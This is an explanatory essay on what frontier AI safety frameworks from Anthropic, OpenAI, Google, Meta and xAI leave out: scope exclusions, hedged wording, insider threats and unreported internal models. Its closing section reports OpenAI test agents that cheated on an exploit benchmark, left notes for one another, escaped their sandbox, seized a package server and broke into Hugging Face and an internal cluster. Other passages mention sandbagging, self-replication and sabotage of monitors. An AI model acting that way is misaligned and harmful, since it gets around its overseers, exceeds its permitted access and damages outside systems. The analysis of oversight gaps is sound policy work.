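# What AI safety frameworks decline to promise, and the gaps this leaves

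## What is an AI safety framework, and in what ways can it decline to promise something?

An AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will identify and manage severe risks from its most capable models. Typical worries are that a model could work against the people in charge of it, break into the computers that run a power grid, or help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organisation METR counted twelve published frameworks.

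In these documents, companies make promises and also state, sometimes in the same sentence, what they are not promising. They may leave out some harms, say they cannot assure certain outcomes, or commit to some steps only if their rivals take them too. These passages are easy to skim, but the strength of the promises depends on them.

### From a risk to a decision

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the usual framework as starting with a risk domain, a kind of harm that the company has decided to watch for. The Forum considers frameworks most useful where a model adds danger beyond that of existing tools such as search engines, where the harm would be very large, where there is a credible path to it, and where it could be immediate or irreversible. Every member covers at least two of three domains: chemical, biological,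 radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour by the AI.

Within a domain, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it will require stronger safeguards. In biology, this might be the ability to significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make a known pathogen. Staff then run evaluations to find out whether a new model has reached the threshold. They may ask the model technical questions or run an uplift trial, which compares how well novices do a task with and without the model's help. Anthropic used both kinds of test on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such results mean little unless the testers work hard to bring out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. METR found elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks.

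If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards. Some, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limit misuse. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters. Someone then has to decide whether the residual risk, the risk that remains despite the safeguards, is low enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process.

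The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of rule an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model can do a certain thing, the company will respond in a certain way. Uncertainty about what the model can do may be enough to trigger the response. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

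Companies rely on their own judgement at every link, though. Frameworks rarely contain the kind of numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. Bengio and colleagues also found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. A company may measure a model's danger against a fixed date in the past, or it may consider only marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to that already posed by other available models. The Forum warns that the marginal approach can produce "risk creep", in which each release adds a little more risk to the last. A company could then follow its framework fully and still accept more danger each year.

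Not every framework has all of these parts. All twelve in METR's comparison include safeguards on deployment and a provision for updating the text. Nine have capability thresholds, and only eight include conditions under which the company would halt development.

### From voluntary policies to legal duties

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that December and called it a "living document", a phrase Anthropic now also uses for its own policy.

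The practice spread at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), agreeing to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later. The signatories agreed to define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. "In the extreme", they committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

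That last commitment is firm. But all the commitments are voluntary, and the signatories themselves set the thresholds and assess whether a model has crossed them. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, qualifying, among other things, risk assessment during training and the role of governments in setting thresholds. The signatories need not publish information where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also said their approaches may change, and promised to publish any changes with their reasons.

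Lawmakers have since made part of this compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and a European Union code of practice sets out similar expectations. OpenAI (2026) responded with a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit the new legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

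These frameworks change quickly. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated the policy's web page, on 2 December. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

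### The papers around the frameworks

Companies and governments also limit what they promise about AI safety in several other kinds of document, written for different readers. A company publishes a system card with a new model to give users and outside researchers the model's test results and known limitations. In a risk report, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires, a company makes its case to the public and outside reviewers about how large the overall risks from its models are and whether the benefits justify them. Standards bodies write technical standards to give companies and their auditors a common procedure for managing risk. Legislators write laws to tell companies what they must do and to give regulators and courts a rule to apply. Companies use investor filings to warn potential shareholders about risks to the business.

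### Six ways to promise less

Imagine a company whose safety framework contains this sentence:

> We will test every model we build, and nobody will use any of them to make a biological weapon.

The sentence makes a full but rash promise. The company's lawyer begins editing it by asking which models and which people it covers.

> We will test every model we release to the public, and nobody without scientific training will use any of them to make a biological weapon.

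This is a scope exclusion, which places a harm, an actor, a model or an activity outside the document. The new sentence no longer covers trained biologists or models that the company uses only in-house. Scope exclusions are hard to spot because the new sentence sounds as firm as the old one. Many are in definitions. The Seoul commitments, for instance, apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

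Next the lawyer deals with the word "nobody".

> We will test every model we release to the public, and add safeguards to stop people without scientific training from using it to make a biological weapon. We cannot guarantee that the safeguards will always work.

The company now promises measures but no longer promises the outcome, which is a non-guarantee. The scientists who run the tests then ask to add a line: "Our tests may miss abilities that a model has." This caveat about evidence is closely related to the non-guarantee, but it concerns what the company knows today rather than what will happen later. It also qualifies every future announcement that a model has stayed below a threshold. The scientists have good reason to ask for it, because Bengio and colleagues report that models are increasingly likely to recognise when they are in a test and to behave differently there than in ordinary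 use.

The head of strategy worries about falling behind and adds an opening clause, "As long as our main competitors do the same", which makes the promise a conditional commitment. Conditions are not necessarily suspect. A capability threshold is also a condition, but it ties the duty to the danger, because the duty begins when the model becomes more capable. A clause about competitors can suspend the duty for reasons outside the company's control, even though the model is as dangerous as before. Anthropic's current policy contains a set of commitments that depend on competitors in this way.

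Then somebody changes "will" to "aim to". The subject of the sentence is the same and so are the measures, but the force is weaker. "May", "goal" and "where appropriate" do the same work, and Anthropic uses the device openly when it describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals and not hard commitments. Last comes a reserved right to change, and the finished text reads:

> As long as our main competitors do the same, we aim to test every model we release to the public, and to add safeguards to stop people without scientific training from using it to make a biological weapon. We cannot guarantee that the safeguards will always work. Our tests may miss some of a model's abilities. We may change this policy at any time.

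Very little of the promise is left. If competitors test their models and the company has not yet amended the policy, it must at least intend to test its own. A critic could show that the company lied if it never had that intention, but could hardly prove any other breach.

A right to change is common in law. The model rules for commercial contracts from UNIDROIT (2004), an intergovernmental institute, let either side end a contract of indefinite length by giving notice a reasonable time in advance, on the principle that contracts should not bind people forever. The invented company gives no reasons for changes, whereas the Seoul signatories have to explain theirs. It also offers no notice, so it could rewrite the policy on the morning that a model crosses the threshold.

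### Promising an effort and promising a result

The invented sentence can still impose a duty even though it refuses to guarantee the outcome. Contract lawyers have long separated a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts, and UNIDROIT illustrates the difference with two distributors. One promises to sell 15,000 items in a year and sells 13,000. It has broken its promise, however hard it worked. The other promises its best efforts to expand sales, with no figure attached. It must do everything that a reasonable firm in its position would do, such as advertising, visiting customers and providing proper service, and it is in breach if it does nothing. The later edition, UNIDROIT (2016), keeps this rule.

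Whether a party owes a result or only an effort depends partly on the wording of the promise and partly on how risky the task is. A party that agrees that "the work will be completed before 31 December" promises a result, while one that agrees "to try to complete" it by then promises an effort. A space agency whose past launches failed 22% of the time cannot be expected to guarantee that a satellite will reach orbit, so it owes only the diligence that such launches call for. By contrast, a supplier who promises twenty tons of steel on 30 June has to deliver the steel.

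Preventing every misuse of an AI model looks much more like launching a satellite than delivering steel, because attackers keep trying new methods and the company's safeguards are imperfect. A company that declines to guarantee that nobody will misuse its model therefore still has a duty to try to prevent misuse. The required effort may even be high, since UNIDROIT expects more from a highly specialised firm chosen for its expertise than from a less sophisticated one.

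The same reasoning counts against some of the softer wording. One contract can require best efforts on some tasks and guaranteed results on others. A firm that repairs a machine may owe only its best efforts on the repair as a whole and still have an absolute duty to replace certain parts. Similarly, an AI company cannot control what every user will attempt, but it can control whether it runs a test before release or publishes a report on the date it named. "We aim to prevent misuse" is therefore reasonable, but "we aim to test our models" is much harder to excuse, because uncertainty about attackers does not stop a company from committing to its own tests.

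The comparison with contracts is limited because a published framework has no other party who paid for it and could sue over it. Even under a contract, UNIDROIT notes, an outsider gains no rights merely because the performance would benefit them, and most people whom a safety framework might protect are such outsiders. Laws that require a company to comply with its own framework change this somewhat by giving the state a claim.

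The test for reasonable effort is what a similar party would do in similar circumstances. Only a dozen or so companies have published frameworks, all within a few years, so if most of them tested their models poorly, poor testing might start to look normal. UNIDROIT's rule on the quality of performance addresses a similar problem by requiring performance to be reasonable as well as average. In its example, a company in a country with mediocre cooking orders an anniversary banquet from a renowned restaurant in Paris. The restaurant must still cook to Parisian standards.

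## Which harms do the company frameworks leave out by definition?

Even a strict safety framework obliges a company to deal only with the harms it covers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which develops the Grok models, each cover a different set. All five include chemical and biological weapons, but they differ on cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and mass persuasion. Some of their reasons for leaving a harm out are much better than others.

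### Five scope clauses

The opening pages of a company's framework tend to limit it to the worst harms and leave the rest to other policies. Anthropic calls its policy "not designed to be comprehensive" and limits it to the catastrophic risks that the company prioritises most. Its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and its research on AI's effects on society deal with other concerns. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* are similarly limited to severe or catastrophic risks and mention a wider set of practices for everything else.

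OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which by its definition means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. Google and Meta give no figures. OpenAI says it set its threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

On paper, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) has the widest scope. It covers harms that may affect public health, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. xAI takes much of this wording from the European Union's code of practice. The framework also leaves the company room to assess other risks.

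| Company | Version and date | Domains with thresholds or required safeguards | Domains under study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, known and novel; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | None listed |
| OpenAI | 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Nuclear and radiological weapons; long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication; undermining safeguards |
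| Google | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research and misalignment; harmful manipulation | None separate, but Google calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory" |
| Meta | 2, 7 April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks, including mass scams; loss of control | Nuclear and radiological weapons; physical autonomy; further ways of losing control |
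| xAI | 30 June 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | None listed |

OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the five. Most of it dates to December 2023, Constantin reported, and OpenAI no longer thinks the framework fits the systems it builds. The company announced a rewrite in August, but the new version does not seem to have appeared by early December.

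Anthropic is the only one of the companies without a threshold for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at that level. The same skills would not make an Anthropic model cross any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's risk reports must cover at least the threats behind its thresholds, but the company can choose whether to discuss cyberattacks in them as well, or to restrict the model under its other policies.

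### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI makes a capability a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards, only if the capability creates a risk that meets five criteria. Two hypothetical harms show how the criteria work. In the first, criminals tell a model to shut down a region's power grid, and the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in the control systems. In the second, hospitals rely on AI to read scans for twenty years, their doctors lose the skill, and thousands of patients die from AI mistakes that an earlier generation of doctors would have caught.

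| Criterion | Attack on the power grid | Loss of medical skill |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: a causal path leads from frontier AI to severe harm | Passes. The model finds the flaws, exploits them and cuts the power | Passes. Doctors stop practising and can no longer catch errors |
| Measurable: tests of the model's abilities closely track the potential for harm | Passes. Testers can have the model attack well-defended practice systems | Doubtful. The harm depends more on how hospitals use the model than on what it can do |
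| Severe: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Passes if the outage is wide and long enough | Passes |
| Net new: impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that attacker with existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Passes. The same attack used to take a team of experts | Passes. Without AI, doctors would have kept reading scans |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it | Passes. The harm starts when the power fails | Fails. The deaths build up slowly, and hospitals could retrain their doctors |

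The loss of medical skill might kill more people than the blackout, but it stays outside the framework because it happens too slowly, and a harm has to pass every test however severe it is. A decent argument for this is that a framework mostly governs decisions about whether to release a model, and slow harms leave time after the release for regulators, hospitals or the company to notice and react. That only works if somebody is watching for them. A slow harm can also pass the last test if nothing can stop it, but people may discover that only after years of damage.

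Meta, whose earlier framework helped to inspire OpenAI's criteria, acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may unfold gradually or be partly remediable. It says these harms "remain serious" and that other processes outside the framework deal with them. Readers of the framework cannot tell whether those processes have thresholds or could stop a release.

The measurability criterion differs from the others because it depends on the state of the science. A harm may fail it simply because nobody has built a good test yet. That is a reason to build one, but it is not evidence of how likely the harm is.

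The way OpenAI defines "net new" harm mostly prevents it from excluding a harm on the grounds that its rivals' models already make that harm possible. OpenAI compares against the tools available without frontier AI, and gives 2021 as an example baseline. Google similarly measures the added harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a baseline fixed in the past, a harm does not drop out of scope just because AI in general has become more dangerous.

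### Outcomes at Meta and plain words at Anthropic

Meta has four criteria. None is a separate test of measurability, but a harm counts as plausible only if staff can define a threat scenario that they can simulate, which has much the same effect. Staff and, where appropriate, outside experts then start with a catastrophic outcome that the company must try to prevent, work out scenarios that could cause it, and identify which model abilities could contribute.

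One outcome is a cheaper or easier cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Testing begins with simple hacking puzzles, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If its success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk as moderate or lower. A model that scores at least 75% in any category gets a provisional rating of high and goes on to harder tests. It might keep that rating if it breaks into a realistic corporate-scale network from start to finish without setting off an alert.

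Meta also broadened its main test in the 2026 version, from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario to whether it could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta defines contributing substantially as being a material factor, so a model that is one cause among several can count.

Meta argues for this approach on the grounds that the disasters worth preventing change less than models' abilities. But the approach works only for disasters that someone has listed. Meta concedes in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario, and it expects to add outcomes over time. For loss of control, it does not try to list the final harms, because many may be unforeseeable. Instead, it lists two failures that could lead to them: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor the model in operation.

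Google and xAI publish no such criteria. Google says it chose its domains because early research suggested they were the most likely sources of significant or severe risk. xAI gives nearly the same reason and also follows the European code.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning". In a footnote, it describes this as the danger of the very worst harms that advanced AI could do, such as threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It deals with statutory definitions, such as the one in California's Senate Bill 53, in separate compliance documents. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently from the company's Preparedness Framework.

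Because Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense, it can include any harm that is terrible enough, whereas a company with a fixed death toll as its threshold might ignore a harm that falls just short. But an outsider can hardly ever show that Anthropic was wrong to leave something out. Anthropic's examples also suggest a higher bar than OpenAI's. A cyberattack that killed 5,000 people would be severe harm by OpenAI's definition, but it probably would not threaten humanity's existence or destabilise global systems, as Anthropic's examples would.

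Anthropic partly makes up for this in its risk reports, where it must document its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Readers can therefore inspect those criteria, though they have to look for them in a report that comes out every three to six months.

Anthropic also narrows one of its own thresholds, automated research and development. The threshold covers any field in which very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which is easier to assess and probably suits the models' strengths. It adds that automated AI research alone could make all the other threats develop very quickly. That is a fair reason to start there, but a model that is unusually good at designing weapons and mediocre at AI research would have no dedicated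 test under this threshold.

### Risks that companies study without setting a threshold

OpenAI's framework places some abilities in a middle group, called research categories, between those it covers and those it ignores. These abilities could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the five criteria. OpenAI promises to develop its account of the threat, improve the tests and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". Its internal advisory group periodically reviews the results and considers whether to recommend changes.

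Three of the five research categories concern a model's ability to get around its developers or operate without them:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation means surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.
- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in the code that is supposed to restrain the model.

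Sandbagging, another research category, is deliberately performing differently in a test than in real use. The last covers nuclear and radiological weapons.

None of these has a threshold that could delay a release by itself, but some can add to the safeguards required for a model that is already dangerous in another way. For example, if a model has reached the High level for cyberattacks and testers find that it can also sabotage its monitors, OpenAI's listed response is to require safeguards that work despite the sabotage. For autonomous replication, the only listed response is to make it a tracked category. OpenAI titles the column of responses "potential response", so even these steps are not quite promises.

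OpenAI used to track autonomous replication as part of a category called model autonomy. In 2025, it moved replication and long-range autonomy to its research list because its accounts of the threats were not mature enough, while making self-improvement a tracked category of its own. Later events make the move to the research list look optimistic. Constantin reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing in 2026. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated it. The break-in resembles what OpenAI was studying as long-range autonomy, and it happened before the science had matured.

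Google uses the word "tracked" differently. Its tracked capability levels are thresholds for significant harm that falls short of severe, and reaching one has consequences. A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then has to assess the remaining risk periodically, including the risk from sensitive uses inside the company, and add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. Before the April 2026 version of its framework, Google classed misalignment as exploratory, so immature science did not stop it from setting a threshold.

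Meta calls its middle group "emerging" outcomes. It includes physical autonomy, such as a model directing a swarm of commercial drones to injure people. Meta says only that it may adopt a simple test that could rule this out. If a model cannot fly a simulated drone from down the street to a particular piece of furniture in a house, it probably could not do so in the real world either. Meta also lists a gradual loss of human oversight, in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose their own skills. This resembles the invented hospital example, except that the lost skill is supervising AI.

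Companies treat nuclear weapons differently. Google and xAI include them alongside chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI argues that the expertise for building a working bomb is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Meta considers materials a stronger bottleneck than expert knowledge. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons, although a threshold it added in March 2025 also covered radiological and nuclear ones.

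The difficulty of getting materials is a better reason for exclusion than secrecy, because it implies that even a very knowledgeable model would add little danger. Secrecy only keeps the company from measuring the danger, which is a reason to ask a government for help. OpenAI does promise to work with US national security officials, and it tests whether its models refuse dangerous questions about weapons. Both reasons for exclusion are weaker for radiological weapons, since hospitals and factories routinely use radioactive material.

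### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework, in December 2023. At the Critical level, a model could produce content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium", the second of four levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That month, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and stopped evaluating models specifically for it.

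OpenAI gave two reasons for leaving out persuasion. The framework deals with a specific definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The company also believes that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails, though the reference to severe harm suggests that it is the severity criterion.

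OpenAI also named substitutes. Its announcement of the change, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, lists the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI adds that it studies the persuasive and emotional effects of its models. It also helps steer C2PA, a group that develops standards for showing where digital content came from, and has supported state bills on the subject in Florida and California.

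These measures restrict what customers may do, help to catch those who break the rules, or help the public to recognise AI content. None of them sets a capability threshold, meaning a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to strengthen its safeguards or delay a release.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This slightly overstates the company's position, since a harm can be serious without meeting the entry criteria. Goldman and Kahn found that experts were divided about the new framework. Several praised its clearer risk categories and its attention to autonomous replication, while some critics objected in particular to the removal of persuasion.

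The fullest objection comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion and that other teams at OpenAI can handle the medium level, but argues that no social response could cope with a model at the old Critical level, even with advance warning. Mowshowitz adds that the purpose of a preparedness framework is to track risks long before they become problems. When Mowshowitz consulted OpenAI's own o3 model, its output also described the company's argument as unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

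Much of this dispute depends on how persuasive the model is assumed to be. A somewhat persuasive chatbot probably does not threaten thousands of lives, but a model that could talk almost anyone into anything could persuade power grid operators to shut the grid down, and would then plausibly pass all five tests. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because of what future models might do, so it is hard to see why it should judge persuasion only by what current models can do.

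Google reached a different conclusion from similar facts and includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model meets it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google must assess the safeguards and decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google agrees that this harm would develop more slowly than others and that society can defend itself, but it uses those points only to argue against very costly security for the model's weights, not to remove the threshold. It warns that research on the subject is at an early stage and that the threshold may change substantially.

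xAI names harmful manipulation as one of its four main domains, but then describes its specific tests and safeguards for the other three only. Manipulation gets the general risk procedure. In Meta's framework, persuasion appears mainly as a tool for crime, in personalised phishing messages and scams that involve long grooming of the victim. OpenAI likewise still studies social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information, as part of long-range autonomy. The two companies have left out political and mass persuasion more than persuasion as such.

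OpenAI rated its models' persuasiveness until it dropped the category, so it could hardly argue that persuasion is too vague to measure. The danger may well be net new, too, because one model can talk to a very large number of people at once, while a campaign can hire only a limited number of canvassers.

The severity test is harder for persuasion to meet. A model that changed many voters' minds about economic policy might swing an election, but the deaths or losses that OpenAI's definition requires would be difficult to trace to the model. Leaving persuasion out of the tracked categories is therefore defensible for models at the medium level.

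Dropping persuasion altogether is much harder to defend. In the same revision that removed it, OpenAI created research categories for risks that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It included nuclear weapons, which it says it cannot fully study, but left out persuasion, for which it already had tests. The appeal to society's role does not help much either, because governments and voters cannot prepare for persuasive models without knowing how persuasive the models are.

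OpenAI still addresses persuasion in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the assessment and mitigation of harmful manipulation, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Since the company already has to do some of this work for that legal document, making persuasion a research category in its main framework would probably take little extra work.

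## Which attackers, models and stages of development fall outside the safeguards?

A framework can cover a harm without covering every way it could happen. Its safeguards may apply only to attackers outside the company, to models the public can use, or to dangers that arise after testing ends. For example, OpenAI's framework has thresholds for cyberattacks, but OpenAI was not monitoring the test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

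### Employees who might steal a model

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It uses the third, ASL-3, for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 includes a security standard, which lists the kinds of attacker that Anthropic must prevent from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Eight days earlier, it had removed some kinds of attacker from that list in version 2.2 of its policy.

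Anthropic notes on the policy's web page that the change was to a footnote. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. The new one excludes every state-compromised insider, and also sophisticated insiders who act on their own behalf. The standard therefore does not require Anthropic to be able to stop an engineer who knows its systems well from copying the weights and selling them.

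Anthropic's changelog gives a reason for each of the two dangers in question. With weapons, Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using a model without its filters. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the filters on almost any question, than from theft. Only a few employees might be able to steal the model, so they hardly affected the risk. With automated AI research, the danger was that a model would sabotage the company from the inside, which it could do without being stolen.

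The argument about sabotage is reasonable, but the one about weapons is weaker. A single thief can publish the weights, and then large numbers of people do have a model without filters. A company cannot recall a stolen copy the way it can patch a jailbreak. Few employees could manage the theft, but it takes only one. Anthropic could reply that a spy would want to keep the weights secret. That is plausible, but an employee with a grudge or a cause might still publish them.

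Anthropic relaxed the standard a week before it had to meet it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company changed its mind about the danger or found the old standard too hard. A notice period would have removed that doubt. Anthropic did publish the change and its reasons, so readers can at least judge the argument.

An attacker outside the standard may still face defences. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3 security that included an insider threat programme, simulated insider attacks, and a rule that several people must approve access to the weights. The footnote removes the duty to make such measures good enough to stop a skilled employee.

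Anthropic's current policy does address insiders at its most demanding threshold, automated research and development. It recommends that developers at this threshold make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the controls bind everyone up to the chief executive. But this is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for concerning behaviour by people and models.

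In July 2026, Anthropic also stopped promising fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, saying that some information was too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows. The precaution is sensible, but it is somewhat at odds with the idea that insiders hardly affect the risk.

OpenAI's framework requires security planning for models at its High level to address "both external and internal threats". It does not say how skilled an insider the defences must withstand, so an outsider would struggle to show that they fell short. Anthropic's exclusion is easier to criticise because it is more precise.

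### Models that a risk report can leave out

Anthropic's risk reports must cover every model that is publicly available on a chosen coverage date. Of the models that only staff use, the reports must cover those that Anthropic has determined, by the time of publication, could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. The risks that count are those from misalignment in high-stakes settings and from automated research. Any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically.

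The coverage date can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic may include later information but does not promise that this information will be complete. Anthropic introduced this rule in July 2026 so that staff could write a thorough report without adding very recent changes at short notice.

Between reports, Anthropic also has 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model once it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model whose risks it has publicly analysed.

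Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 October with a coverage date of 1 September. Its researchers start using a new model on 5 September, so the report can leave it out. On 25 September, staff conclude that the model is significantly riskier than its predecessors. Anthropic then has until 25 October to publish its analysis, about seven weeks after its researchers started using the model. The deadline is counted from the day the company reaches its conclusion, and the policy doesn't limit how long reaching one can take. However, the next regular report must explain how Anthropic decided to use such a model and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

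The test for internal models does not mention weapons. An internal model could be much better at designing pathogens than anything Anthropic has released, and the company could still leave it out of the report if it was no more dangerous in the two ways the test does cover. That makes sense as long as only trustworthy people can reach the model, but Anthropic's security standard does not commit it to stopping a skilled employee from stealing the model. Together, the two exclusions leave a gap that neither would leave alone. The gap may be small in practice, because a model that is much better at biology would probably be better at research too.

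### Internal use and released weights

OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risk. This includes "significant agents deployed only internally" if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. An agent here is a model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps. OpenAI's rule therefore has a wide reach, but the safeguards it leads to depend on the danger:

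| Danger, at the High level | What OpenAI requires for use inside the company | What it requires before outside release |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse |
| Cyberattacks | Security controls, and safeguards against misalignment if the internal deployment is "large-scale" | Safeguards against misuse |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | Nothing further specific to this danger |

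The last row is odd because a model that speeds up AI research would do most of that work inside the company, where the High level requires only security controls. The next level, Critical, is the first to require OpenAI to have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Google's framework also covers internal use, through its threshold for stealth and situational awareness. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework depends on legal thresholds for the computing power used to develop a model. OpenAI points out that its Preparedness Framework has no such threshold, so it can cover a dangerous model that falls below the legal ones.

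Releasing a model's weights rules out some safeguards. OpenAI's list of safeguards against misuse includes monitoring requests, banning accounts and checking customers' identities, none of which works on a copy running on somebody else's computer. The main safeguard left is the caution trained into the model, which users can remove with further training.

OpenAI's framework partly addresses the release of model weights. A decision to release them can trigger a new assessment, and testers should try retraining the model as an attacker would. But the framework sets no lower capability threshold for released models, so safety depends almost entirely on the tests and the model's own training. Anthropic's policy mentions weights only as something to protect from theft and tampering, and it would need new rules if the company wanted to publish them.

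### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It also ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how this arrangement failed. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI product, played a smaller part. The agents were trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers elsewhere, and no person had told them to attack anyone.

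| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on the package server and found a way onto the internet | A team saw messages and forbidden internet access in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that they did not need to stop it |
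| 4–7 July | Made the server fail through heavy activity | Staff discovered the takeover, took the server offline, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not detect the break-in |
| 13–19 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | An alert on 19 July led staff to the activity, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

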